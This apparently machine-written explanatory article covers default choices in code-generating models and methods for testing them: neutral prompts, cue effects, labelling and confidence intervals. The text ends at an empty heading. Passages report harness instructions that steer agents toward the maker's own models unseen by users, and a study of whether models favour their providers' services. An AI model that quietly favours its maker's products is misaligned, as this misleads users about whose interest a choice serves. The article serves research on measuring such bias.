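# Biases in the default choices of code-generating AI models

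## What a default choice is and when it is a bias

A code model is a language model used to write or complete code. Most requests leave some decisions open. A user may ask for a sign-up page without naming a programming language, or for file storage without naming a company that provides it. The model has to produce something that runs, so it picks an option for each open decision, called a default choice. A default choice is biased if it repeatedly departs from a stated standard, such as what the task needs or what other models choose.

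Take the request "load a table of numbers and print the average". A model might answer with three lines of Python:

```python
import pandas as pd
data = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
print(data["value"].mean())
```

The user asked for almost none of this. Python and pandas, a data-analysis library that has to be installed separately, are both choices. The code assumes a CSV file (plain text with commas between the values) with a particular name, a header row and a column headed "value". It computes the average as the arithmetic mean, not the median. Pandas skips empty cells when it computes a mean, so missing numbers are left out rather than counted as zero. The code also has no error handling, so if the file is missing, the program stops with a message that only a programmer would find helpful.

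Huynh and Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation*, reproduce a real exchange in which a user described a few cleaning steps for a sales table, such as filling in missing prices with the median, without naming a language or library. ChatGPT answered in Python with pandas, made up a name for the input file and included no error handling.

Such code doesn't mark which parts the user asked for and which the model supplied, and ordinary checks often miss the difference. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 small programming tasks, each with one open question and two reference programs that differ only in how they answer it. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks, and 42.7% of the sets had no test that distinguished the two programs. When a model was asked to review the finished code for possible misunderstandings, only 4 of 30 reviews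 identified the open question. Reviews of the written requirement identified it every time, but they listed a median of seven possible ambiguities, so a reader would still have to work out which one mattered. Mitsui planted the open questions deliberately, so the rates for everyday requests could be quite different.

### How a model arrives at a default

A code model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

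$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that, at the point where the program above imports a library, a model at temperature 1 gives pandas a probability of 70%, Python's built-in csv module 20% and a newer library, polars, 10%. (These are invented numbers, and they treat each name as a single token.) Changing the temperature then has the following effect:

| Temperature | pandas | csv | polars |
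|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks pandas every time. A moderate preference can therefore look like an absolute one, and a pick rate (the share of usable responses that contain a given option) is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. Early tokens also constrain later ones, so once a program imports pandas, the rest of it will almost certainly use pandas.

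The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across large collections of text and code, so a library that appears often in public code tends to become a likely continuation. In the second, called post-training, developers adjust the model using example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards, such as a reward for code that passes tests. Either stage can create or change a default, and no one can tell from the finished code alone which stage was responsible.

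Models often give consistent answers to unclear requests, so a consistent answer is poor evidence that the request was clear. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) repeatedly sampled programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 and grouped programs that gave the same outputs on the same inputs. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models' programs kept returning the largest number of any type, while the task's tests required the largest whole number. On MBPP, a standard set of beginner-level Python problems, the samples settled on a single wrong reading in roughly a tenth of the tasks. That share rose above half on versions that omitted requirements or made them ambiguous or contradictory.

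Richter and Papadakis also give a rule for how many samples a claim of stability needs. If *k* samples all fall into one group, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that another sample falls outside it is at most ε, provided that

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

For a 5% chance at 95% confidence, this comes to 59 samples. Their grouping depends only on what programs do, so a pandas program and a plain Python program that print the same average would land in the same group. The finding therefore applies directly to choices such as how to treat missing values, but only by analogy to the choice of a library.

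### Completion, chat and agents

How much a model decides by default depends a good deal on the kind of tool people use it in. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, describe a progression from tools that complete a line, to models that write whole functions or files from a description, to coding agents.

In line completion, the surrounding file already determines most choices. In an example from Huynh and Lin, GitHub Copilot continues from a comment about splitting data into features and a target variable. The language and library were already set. Copilot still chose which column was the target and which columns to leave out, but the programmer could see both choices in the two lines it wrote.

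In a chat, the model may write the whole program and choose its language and libraries. The user can see all of the code and has to copy it somewhere else to run it.

A coding agent is a code model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, installing packages and editing a project. It can make dozens of choices across many files before anyone looks at the result, and the user may read only a summary. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a count of more than 456,000 proposed code changes that five leading agents submitted to over 61,000 software projects in about six months.

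An agent also needs a harness, which is the software around the model, including its standing instructions (the system prompt), its tools and its descriptions of specialised skills. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts the temperature setting as part of the harness. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), documentation from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, likewise describes the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

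Harnesses give the model a lot of text that the user normally does not see. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured a system prompt of about 4,100 tokens in Claude Code, plus 8,700 tokens of descriptions for 18 tools. For Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, the figures were 6,100 and 5,300. Some of this text directly concerns defaults. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and its description restricts the tool to decisions that the model cannot resolve from the request, the code or "sensible defaults". An agent that follows this instruction will settle many open questions without asking.

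The harness can change while the model stays the same. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one model in 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 bug-fixing tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed, yet later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. They did not look at which libraries or services the agent chose, but the result is a good reason to record the harness version alongside the model when reporting an agent's defaults.

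### Bias as departure from a standard

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. When the user's first message named no programming language, Python made up more than a third of the code that ChatGPT wrote. This figure alone does not show whether ChatGPT was biased toward Python, because it does not establish what the share should have been. Many of those tasks may have suited Python well, but some users went on to ask for C++, C or Java, which suggests that the first answer did not suit everyone.

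Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older and more neutral sense, as deviation from a standard. They give the example of a self-driving car that has learned only from traffic in Pittsburgh. Measured against Pittsburgh it may show no statistical bias at all, while measured against the whole United States it does. They conclude that anyone who alleges a bias has to specify the standard. For default choices in code, four standards cover most of the claims that people make:

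- What the task needs. Code that imports NumPy, a numerical library, for a job that plain Python does equally well departs from this standard.
- What comparable models choose. A cloud company's model departs from it by writing that company's services into code more often than other makers' models do on the same prompts.
- Equal treatment of people. A registration form that offers only two genders leaves some users without an accurate answer.
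- A requirement that the user has stated. Someone may write that a program must run on a computer with nothing but Python installed. The choice of library remains open, but pandas is no longer an acceptable answer.

Using pandas in the averaging program can pass one of these standards and fail another. If the file is small, pandas is more than the task needs. If every comparable model also uses pandas, the choice passes the second standard. A model that used the built-in csv module instead would then be biased relative to its peers, even though that module suited the task better. The third standard hardly applies to printing an average, and the result on the fourth depends on what the user wrote.

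Models that learned from much the same public code may share a default, and comparing them will not reveal it as a bias. For example, a form that offers only two genders treats people unequally even if every model produces one. The task standard is also hard to apply, because competent programmers can disagree about what a task needs. A project that will soon have to join and filter several tables might reasonably start with pandas.

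### Intended and unintended defaults

Calling a bias unintended also makes a claim about what the model's maker wanted, which counting generated programs cannot establish. Danks and London note that developers often introduce a bias on purpose, for example to compensate for skewed training data.

There is sometimes direct evidence that a default is intended. The Claude Code system prompt that Park and colleagues reproduce, from October 2026, includes the instruction to "default to the latest and most capable Claude models" when building AI applications. If Claude Code follows it and builds a user's application around a Claude model, that choice is deliberate, even though it may well differ from what other companies' agents choose. The user, who normally does not see the prompt, could easily mistake the choice for the model's independent judgement. In the run that Park and colleagues reproduce,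 the model inside Claude Code was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so the instruction can reach a model that Anthropic did not train.

Evidence can also suggest that a maker does not want a default. Anthropic says its *Frontend Design* plugin, which guides Claude in designing web pages, "intentionally avoids" generic system fonts and "predictable purple gradients". Presumably Anthropic regards these as habits worth correcting, but the description does not show how they arose, or that nobody favoured them during training. For most defaults, no document shows whether the maker wants them, and a tester can then report the departure without saying whether it was intended.

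### Why defaults stick

A default would matter less if developers routinely reconsidered it. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, though its subject is bias in developers' thinking, not in the code. The researchers watched seven students and seven professionals think aloud while working for an hour each on their own projects, with a language model of their choice. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a file or writing a prompt, and judged whether each involved a cognitive bias. They also surveyed 22 other developers.

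They linked 983 of the actions (48.8%) to at least one bias. The share was 56.4% among the 808 actions that involved a language model and about 44% among the rest. (The paper's abstract gives 56.4% as the model-related share of all biased actions, which does not match the counts in its results.) The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but it does not show that using a model causes biased thinking, because the developers chose when to use one and may have done so for harder or less familiar work.

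The category closest to accepting defaults is "suggester preference", which means favouring suggestions from an automated or more systematic source without evidence that they are better. It appeared in 102 of the model-related actions, among 10 of the 14 developers. One, who was building a dashboard and did not want to deal with HTML, asked ChatGPT for a complete Python solution and pasted it in without review. When that failed, he did the same with a second tool until he had a version that ran without errors. Developers later undid or discarded only 22 of the 102 actions, though they had just an hour to reconsider.

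Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether developers keep a particular language, library or service because a model suggested it. They did not vary the defaults to see what people would accept, and their separate category for preferring default options, "resort to default", appeared in none of the sessions, though the surveyed developers rated it as common. All 14 participants used chat, which was also the most common way of working with a model across the sessions. In a chat, a person has to read or at least paste the code. These sessions do not show whether developers scrutinise a coding agent's choices more or less closely than they do code from a chat.

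## Writing prompts that leave the choice open

To measure a model's default choice, a tester needs an open prompt, one that names none of the options being tested. Leaving out the names is often not enough, because a file name, an import line or a job title in the prompt can also push the model toward one option. The tester may then mistake the hint's effect for a default.

### The procedure

1. Name one decision. "Which tools does the model like?" is too vague to count, but "What does the code use to send email?" is specific enough.
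2. List the acceptable options before looking at any output, including the option of using no outside product. When Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, put 100 open prompts to Claude Code, code written from scratch was the most common single label, with 252 of 2,073 identifiable picks. A list of commercial products would have missed all of these.
3. Check that each option can do the task. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built 20 scenarios to test whether models favour their makers' services. For each one they collected official documentation showing that several companies offered a comparable service. They concede that the services still differ in popularity, maturity and exact behaviour.
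4. Write the request without naming any option. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, took their library tasks from an existing benchmark and removed every task whose description mentioned a library from its reference solution. That left 525 of 1,140.
5. Write several paraphrases that keep the requirements the same but change the verb, the sentence structure and the level of formality.
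6. Remove hints from everything else the model receives, including file names, imports, comments, lists of installed packages and any role such as "you are a senior engineer". Start a new session for each prompt, and restore the project to its original state if an agent has edited it.

Instructions about the output need the same check. Twist and colleagues wanted formatted code that a program could extract, but asking for a "Python code block" would have named the language. They asked for a solution and an explanation instead, which usually produced the formatting they needed.

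An instruction can also narrow the decision without naming an option. The plain-language prompts of Catal and colleagues require "one concrete third-party managed service or hosted API", which rules out software that users run themselves. In their main library test, Twist and colleagues told models to use an external library. Both instructions are reasonable for testing which product a model picks, but the results can't show how often it would have used one without being told to.

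Paraphrasing a prompt shows whether a result depends on its wording. Ong and Vikati wrote five phrasings for each of 20 kinds of tool, and on average 76% of the phrasings for a given kind led to the same top pick. Some of the remaining variation is probably chance, since identical prompts can also produce different results. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, ran byte-identical requests at temperature 0 to see whether a bug was fixed, and about 9% of the outcomes flipped between runs. The rate may differ for choices of library or service. A tester should run each wording several times before attributing a difference to the wording.

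### How incidental cues change the choice

The most detailed evidence on hints comes from Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They studied the choice of algorithm, meaning the method that a program uses to compute its answer. They split each prompt into a task specification *s* and a cue *c*, which is a piece of context that does not name an algorithm. The effect of a cue on algorithm *a* is then

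$$\Delta(c,c_0,a)=P(a\mid c,s)-P(a\mid c_0,s)$$

where *c*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline, usually no cue, and the model, the task and the settings stay the same. They call such shifts "algorithm steering", and count a cue as steering when the difference exceeds 15 percentage points in either direction. For example, when the task was to evaluate an arithmetic expression, 14% of programs used Python's `eval` function without a cue and 70% used it when the prompt described the project as a prototype. The effect is 56 points. It matters because `eval` runs text as code, which is dangerous if the text comes from an attacker.

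The main experiment had 46,535 runs over 11 tasks and 15 model configurations. Eight tasks were textbook problems, such as computing Fibonacci numbers, and three were closer to everyday software, such as limiting how many requests a user can send. The prompts used 19 types of cue, including roles, project descriptions, imports, priorities such as speed or memory, comment styles, dates and meaningless identifiers. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each prompt five times at temperature 0. The other configurations answered once, and two of them also ran at higher temperatures. A program identified the algorithm from the structure of the code, and its results matched a manual check in 87 of 100 samples.

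The table gives some of the larger shifts, pooled across the configurations at temperature 0.

| Task | Choice counted | Lower share | Higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every item in a tree | Recursion (a function that calls itself) | Memory is scarce: 0% | Readability matters: 89% |
| Evaluate an expression | `eval` | Interview: 6% | Prototype: 70% |
| Compute Fibonacci numbers | Matrix exponentiation | Junior developer: 0% | Computer science professor: 43% |
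| Compute Fibonacci numbers | Recursion with stored results | No import: 17% | `functools` import: 83% |
| Add up a moving window of values | Updating the previous sum | Correctness matters: 47% | Speed matters: 97% |
| Limit requests | Tracking a sliding time window | Memory is scarce: 4% | No cue: 90% |

Several of these cues strongly suggest a particular answer. For example, importing Python's `functools` module suggests storing a function's results, because the module contains a tool for that. The role prompts also include a preference along with the job title. The professor prompt includes "You prefer algorithms with proven bounds", and the junior developer prompt includes a preference for simple approaches. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of the job title alone.

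The tree task gives the clearest evidence of how models choose among working solutions, because every program in that comparison passed its tests. The request-limiting task gives weak evidence. Only 11% of the programs written under the memory cue passed, so much of that shift was toward code that did not work.

The results for irrelevant cues are harder to interpret. Narula and colleagues added team names, project codenames, colours and random identifiers, and found a shift of more than 15 points in 48% of the combinations of model, task and cue type. The median shift was zero. Chance alone could produce many of these shifts, because with five runs per prompt one unusual answer changes an option's share by 20 points, and the measure takes the largest gap among as many as ten cues. Even at temperature 0, repeating the same prompt produced more than one kind of algorithm in 16.5% of cases.

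A pooled result for the Fibonacci task is more convincing. A memory-saving method appeared in 35% of programs without a cue and in 68% to 84% with a meaningless identifier. The rate without a cue was 46% elsewhere in the study, which gives some idea of the noise but is still well below 68%. Even a bare prompt may therefore give an unrepresentative answer, particularly as real requests usually come with some context. It seems best to test a few neutral contexts alongside the bare prompt and report the results separately.

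Narula and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a cue's meaning from that of its surface form. Using only the Fibonacci task, they worded the message that speed matters in four ways, one of them in capitals. No program used matrix exponentiation without a cue, while 14%, 15%, 17% and 41% did with the four wordings. All four moved the choice in the same direction, which supports the view that meaning drives the effect. The researchers conclude that surface form adds a negligible amount, but this seems too strong, since the lowest and highest shares differ by 26 points.

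The same cue can affect models differently. When given the professor's role, Claude Sonnet 4 used matrix exponentiation and passed every test. GPT-5 attempted it in four of five runs and passed none, while Gemini 3 Flash used plain recursion. When a prompt asked GPT-5 for matrix exponentiation by name, all five programs passed. Across 120 runs that named an algorithm, the models complied in 118. In the other two, GPT-5 failed to produce an unusual tree traversal. Naming each option in a separate prompt is therefore a useful control, because if a model cannot use an option on request, the option's absence from answers to open prompts may reflect ability more than preference.

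Narula and colleagues did not test the choice of libraries, cloud services or designs that span several files, so their percentages should not be applied to those choices. The same method can be used to study them, by holding the task constant, changing one piece of context and counting again.

### Five prompt formats

| Format | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Code prefix: the model continues existing code | Choices within a function, such as an algorithm or how to handle errors | The choice of language, or of any library already imported |
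| Fill-in-the-middle: the model completes gaps in existing code | The choice at a known place in the code | Whether the model would have structured the program this way |
| Plain-language instruction | What the model picks when little else is fixed | What it would pick inside a real project |
| Instruction with a list of options | Which known option the model selects | What it would have picked without the list |
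| Task inside a repository (a project's folder of code) | What an agent adds to a particular project | Whether the model, the harness or the project caused the choice |

Catal and colleagues wrote the same task in four of these formats. One subtask was to publish a batch of messages through a messaging service. The plain-language version was one sentence describing the job. The fill-in-the-middle version supplied a Python function with gaps after the word `import` and in the body, along with an instruction not to change anything else. This format makes the model's choice easy to find, but it puts a service that needs a differently structured program at a disadvantage.

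The version with a list described six services and gave the library and a documentation link for each. It included a note that the order was arbitrary and that the model could use another service. Such a prompt no longer leaves the choice open, but it works well as a follow-up to one that does. If a model uses a service only when it is listed, the model can evidently write code for that service but does not pick it by default. Testers should still shuffle the list between runs, because the order may affect the choice even when the model is told that it is arbitrary.

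For the repository version, Catal and colleagues asked an agent to create ten files. Ong and Vikati started from four small existing projects. When they asked how to deploy a project, Claude Code always picked Vercel as the host for the two JavaScript web applications, but picked Railway in 82% of cases for the Python one. Defaults can therefore differ considerably between repositories.

Repositories also contain more places for hints. Many include a file such as AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for coding agents, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents tend to follow these instructions. A tester should search such files, the documentation and the package list for the names of the options. Removing every hint may make the project unrealistic, so it can be worth testing the project with and without them.

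Plain language is probably the best starting point for testing a claim about a model, and a repository for testing a claim about a coding agent. Testing more than one format is worthwhile, because Catal and colleagues found that changing the format increased some models' preference for their makers' services and reduced it in others.

### Why "which is best?" is a different question

Asking a model which library or language is best measures what it recommends, which may differ from what it uses when writing code, though the answers are easier to count. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to language models the distinction economists make between stated preferences (what someone claims to prefer) and revealed preferences (what they choose in a concrete situation). *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) requires models to carry out the tasks they select, which is a stricter test than a hypothetical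 choice.

Twist and colleagues compared the programming languages that models recommend with the ones they use. They asked eight models to "list, in order" the best languages for five projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, and separately asked them to write the initial code. A model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. The models rarely ranked Python highly for these projects but often used it.

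This comparison is limited because each ranking came from only three responses, and the models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Still, it is plausible that the two questions would get different answers. A request for a ranking prompts the model to compare languages, while a request for a trading platform does not draw attention to the language, so the model can start writing in whichever one is most likely to come next.

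Ong and Vikati used both prompts that request a feature, such as "add user authentication", and prompts that ask for a recommendation, such as "i need a database, what should i use". They describe their work as a study of revealed preferences, but a separate model identified each pick by finding the main recommendation in the response. If an agent has edited a project, the changed files are better evidence of what it chose than its recommendation, which a tester can record separately.

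### An example: sending a confirmation email

Suppose the decision is how a Python program sends a confirmation email. The acceptable options include hosted services such as Resend, SendGrid and Amazon Simple Email Service (SES), as well as Python's built-in `smtplib` module, which sends mail through an ordinary mail server. Code that only prints the message to the screen should not count as an option because it does not send the email. Ong and Vikati's "custom" category for email includes mock notification systems as well as working mail code, so its 22% share is hard to interpret.

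This prompt leaks an answer:

> You are an AWS developer. Complete `ses_mailer.py` so that it sends a confirmation email when a customer places an order. The file already contains `import boto3` and the comment `# transactional email: load API key`.

It never names an email service, but the role, the file name and the import all point to Amazon's. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and boto3 is its Python library. The comment favours hosted services more generally, because "transactional email" is a term such companies use for their product, and an API key is a secret code that identifies a customer to an online service.

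A repaired version is:

> Write a Python function that sends a customer a confirmation email after they place an order.

The language stays because it is not the decision under test, though the result will then apply only to Python. Four paraphrases are:

- "Customers should get an email confirming each order they place. Write this in Python."
- "i need python code to email people a confirmation when they order something"
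- "Please implement order confirmation emails in Python."
- "Using Python, email the customer once an order has gone through to confirm that we received it."

Specifying the programming language could change the answer considerably. In Ong and Vikati's tests, Resend was the pick in 63% of usable email responses across all projects. Its share was 88% in a project built with Next.js, a JavaScript framework for web applications, but in the Python project the most common pick was custom code, at 43%. The model version also matters. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a later test of Claude Fable 5, lists email services among the tools that the model increasingly replaces with code it writes from scratch.

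Some responses will not contain a clear pick, and the tester should decide how to handle them before running anything. In Ong and Vikati's study, 357 of 2,430 responses had no clear pick, including 136 that asked a clarifying question and 68 that asked for permission to proceed. For email, 33 of 135 responses had no clear pick. Resend's share is 63% if these are excluded and 47% if they are included, so a report needs to give both the number of usable responses and the total.

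The tester should record a refusal as a refusal, because rerunning the prompt until the model complies would hide it. If one paraphrase causes most of the refusals, the tester can rewrite it and run the new wording on every model.

A question such as "Do you already have an email provider?" is a sensible reply to an open request and should be counted in its own category. If the test requires a choice, the tester can reply with a neutral answer, such as "No, please go ahead", and report the resulting choices separately. The reply must be the same for every model and every run, because the "no" supplies a fact. If the model only asks for permission to proceed, "Please go ahead" is enough.

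Responses with two options need a little more care:

- If the response mentions SendGrid as an alternative but the code uses Resend, count Resend.
- If the code uses Resend and switches to SendGrid when Resend fails, count half a pick for each. Catal and colleagues divide the credit equally in this way when code refers to several companies' services.
- If the response offers two complete programs and leaves the user to choose, record that it made no single choice. Taking the first program would turn the order of presentation into a preference.
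- If the two products do different jobs, treat them as separate decisions. In one of Ong and Vikati's examples, the prompt asked for a database and the response recommended PostgreSQL, a database, together with Drizzle, a library for working with databases. The extraction recorded Drizzle as the main pick, which does not answer the question that the prompt had asked.

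## Counting choices, comparing them and reproducing the result

After the last run, the tester has a folder of responses and needs a count. The step in between is attribution, which means deciding, by rule or by a reader, which option a piece of generated code has chosen. Consider this answer to the request for a confirmation email:

```python
import smtplib

# Resend would also work here
with smtplib.SMTP("smtp.sendgrid.net", 587) as server:
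    server.starttls()
    server.login("apikey", API_KEY)
    server.send_message(message)
```

The email goes out through SendGrid, whose server address appears in the call to `smtplib.SMTP`. A rule based on import statements would record `smtplib`, and a search for product names would find both Resend and SendGrid.

### Three ways to label a response

The easiest way to count choices is with a program that searches for import statements and keywords. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can rerun it. Searching for import statements misses code that calls an online service directly over the web instead of through the company's library. It can also be too coarse, since importing `boto3` shows that a program uses Amazon's cloud but not which of its services. Searching for keywords catches more of these cases, but it also picks up options that the model only discussed.

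Ong and Vikati counted main picks, recommended alternatives and passing mentions separately, which shows how large that second error can be. Redux, a library for managing data in a web application, was never the main pick in 88 usable responses but was mentioned 23 times. The package manager yarn was the main pick once and an alternative 51 times. A keyword count would have made both look like regular choices.

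A second language model can read a whole response and distinguish the chosen option from the alternatives. It handles unusual code better than a rule does, and it can label code written from scratch, which has no product name to search for. But it may name a pick where there was none, or record the wrong decision, as in the database question labeled Drizzle. Its labels can also vary between runs and change when its maker updates it. The tester can reduce these errors by giving the labeling model the fixed list of options, including "no clear pick", and requiring it to quote the line of code that supports its label. The tester should also hide which model wrote the response.

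Human readers can follow the program and work out where the email goes, but they are slow, get tired and disagree about borderline cases. A reader who expects a bias may also label doubtful cases as examples of it. For a large test, it seems sensible to have a rule label the clear cases and a second model label the rest, with people checking a sample of both.

### Checking the labels by hand

The sample should be random and include responses from every model, as well as some that the automatic method marked as having no pick. Two people label it independently, without seeing the automatic labels or the names of the models. Their disagreements show where the written rules are unclear.

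Simple agreement can be misleading, because two labellers who both say "X" nearly all the time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose that a rule and a reader label the same 100 responses (these figures are invented):

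| | Reader: X | Reader: not X |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: X | 50 | 9 |
| Rule: not X | 5 | 36 |

The rule and the reader agree on 86 of the 100 responses, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.86. The rule classifies 59% of responses as choosing X and the reader 55%, so chance agreement is 0.59 × 0.55 + 0.41 × 0.45, or 0.509. Kappa is then 0.71. Suppose instead that both had classified the same 90 responses as choosing X and had disagreed on the other ten, with each classifying five of them as X. Agreement would be higher, at 90%, but kappa would be slightly below zero, and the rule would have missed all five responses that the reader classified as not choosing X.

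Kappa does not show whether the errors favour one model, which matters more for a claim of bias. Suppose two models each use service X in half of their responses. One nearly always uses X's official library, and the rule detects 95% of its uses. The other often calls X over the web, and the rule detects only 70%. With no false detections, the measured pick rates are 47.5% and 35%, so the rule alone creates a 12.5-point gap. Equal error rates across models would shrink a real gap but not create one, so the tester should report error rates for each model separately.

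### Pick rates and their uncertainty

As a formula, the pick rate of option *a* is

$$\hat p_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{i,a}$$

Here *n* is the number of usable responses, and *w<sub>i,a</sub>* is the credit for option *a* in response *i*. The credit is 1 if the response uses only that option and 0 if it does not use it. Two options that share a job get half each, so the credits in every response add up to 1.

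A pick rate of 100% can be based on a small share of usable responses. Ong and Vikati report that Celery, a tool for running background jobs, accounted for 100% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's picks in their Python project, but only 61% of responses to that question, across three models, had a usable pick. If some models respond with questions more often than others, excluding those responses can also make the comparison less fair.

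A pick rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved it. The Wilson interval works well for yes-or-no counts:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. If a model picks X in 62 of 100 independent runs, the interval is 52% to 71%.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For Vercel's 86 picks out of 86 in Ong and Vikati's JavaScript projects, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no uncertainty remained, while Wilson's gives 96% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue more generally against formulas that rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating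 an average as normally distributed when the sample is large. They found that in small tests these formulas usually produce error bars that are much too narrow.

Wilson's formula assumes that each credit is 0 or 1. When many responses split the credit, the tester should calculate the error from the spread of the credits instead. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the formula for yes-or-no scores tends to overstate the error for fractional ones.

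### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a model answers 20 prompts five times each and picks service X in 62 of the 100 runs. Three comparison models also answer each prompt five times and together pick X in 123 of 300 runs. These three provide the baseline, the pick rate expected without the suspected bias.

The pick rates are 62% and 41%, so the gap is 21 percentage points. If all runs are independent, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) is

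$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{100}+\frac{0.41\times0.59}{300}}=0.056$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 11 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 10 to 32 points.

The runs are probably not independent. One prompt may mention a detail that leads to X almost every time, while another rarely does. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much the runs of one prompt resemble each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if a prompt always gets the same choice. With *m* runs per prompt, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect:

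$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the model's 100 runs contain about as much information as 29 independent ones. The standard error of the gap grows by a factor of the square root of 3.4, from 5.6 to 10.4 points, and the interval becomes roughly 1 to 41. This interval is still slightly too narrow. With so few prompts, a multiplier a little above 2 is more suitable than 1.96, and using it lowers the bottom of the interval to about zero.

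Ignoring this problem can make the standard error much too small. Miller recalculated the standard errors on several standard tests using results from Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and its standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for questions about the same passage resembling each other. On RACE-H, the increase was only 10%, so a tester has to measure the resemblance rather than assume a standard correction.

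If every prompt has the same number of runs, the tester can calculate the standard error of the average pick rate without estimating ρ. The tester calculates a pick rate for each prompt, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of prompts. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for calculations of this kind.

Paraphrases can create the same problem at a higher level. If the 20 prompts are five wordings of four tasks, the test has only four independent tasks and provides little evidence about other tasks a user might bring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, and checking how much the result varies. The 80 direct subtasks that Catal and colleagues wrote come from 20 scenarios, so the scenario is the safer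 unit for calculating a confidence interval.

The baseline is an average, so it can hide differences between the comparison models, and the interval doesn't show them. The models' 123 picks could be split 25, 37 and 61, for example. One of them would then choose X almost exactly as often as the suspected model, and the claim that the suspected model is unusual would look much weaker. A report should therefore give each comparison model's rate as well as the average. The interval also covers only these three models, and a different three might have produced a different baseline.

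### More prompts or more runs?

With *k* prompts and *m* runs of each, the variance of a model's pick rate is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Adding runs shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The first term remains however often the tester repeats the same prompts, because it reflects the luck of having chosen those prompts and not others. Adding prompts shrinks both. In the invented example, with the same pick rates and a correlation of 0.6, the intervals would be:

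| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Runs per model | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 1 to 41 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 1 to 41 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 7 to 35 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 to 32 points |

Doubling the runs barely changes the interval. Spreading the original 100 runs over 100 prompts makes it about as narrow as in the first calculation. However, this requires writing 100 different prompts, and running each one only once can't show whether it gives a stable answer. Two or three runs per prompt are probably a good compromise.

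Lowering the temperature to zero is not a substitute for using more prompts. Miller advises against lowering it to zero unless that setting is what is being tested. In his example of a true-or-false test, doing so removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which rerunning the questions cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average.

He suggests reading the model's probabilities directly when its maker provides them. This could suit a fill-in-the-middle prompt with a gap straight after the word `import`. One request would show, for example, that pandas has a 70% chance of being chosen, so the tester doesn't need to sample the answer many times. The method does not work when the model reasons at length before choosing, and it takes more care when a library's name consists of several tokens.

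### Comparing models prompt by prompt

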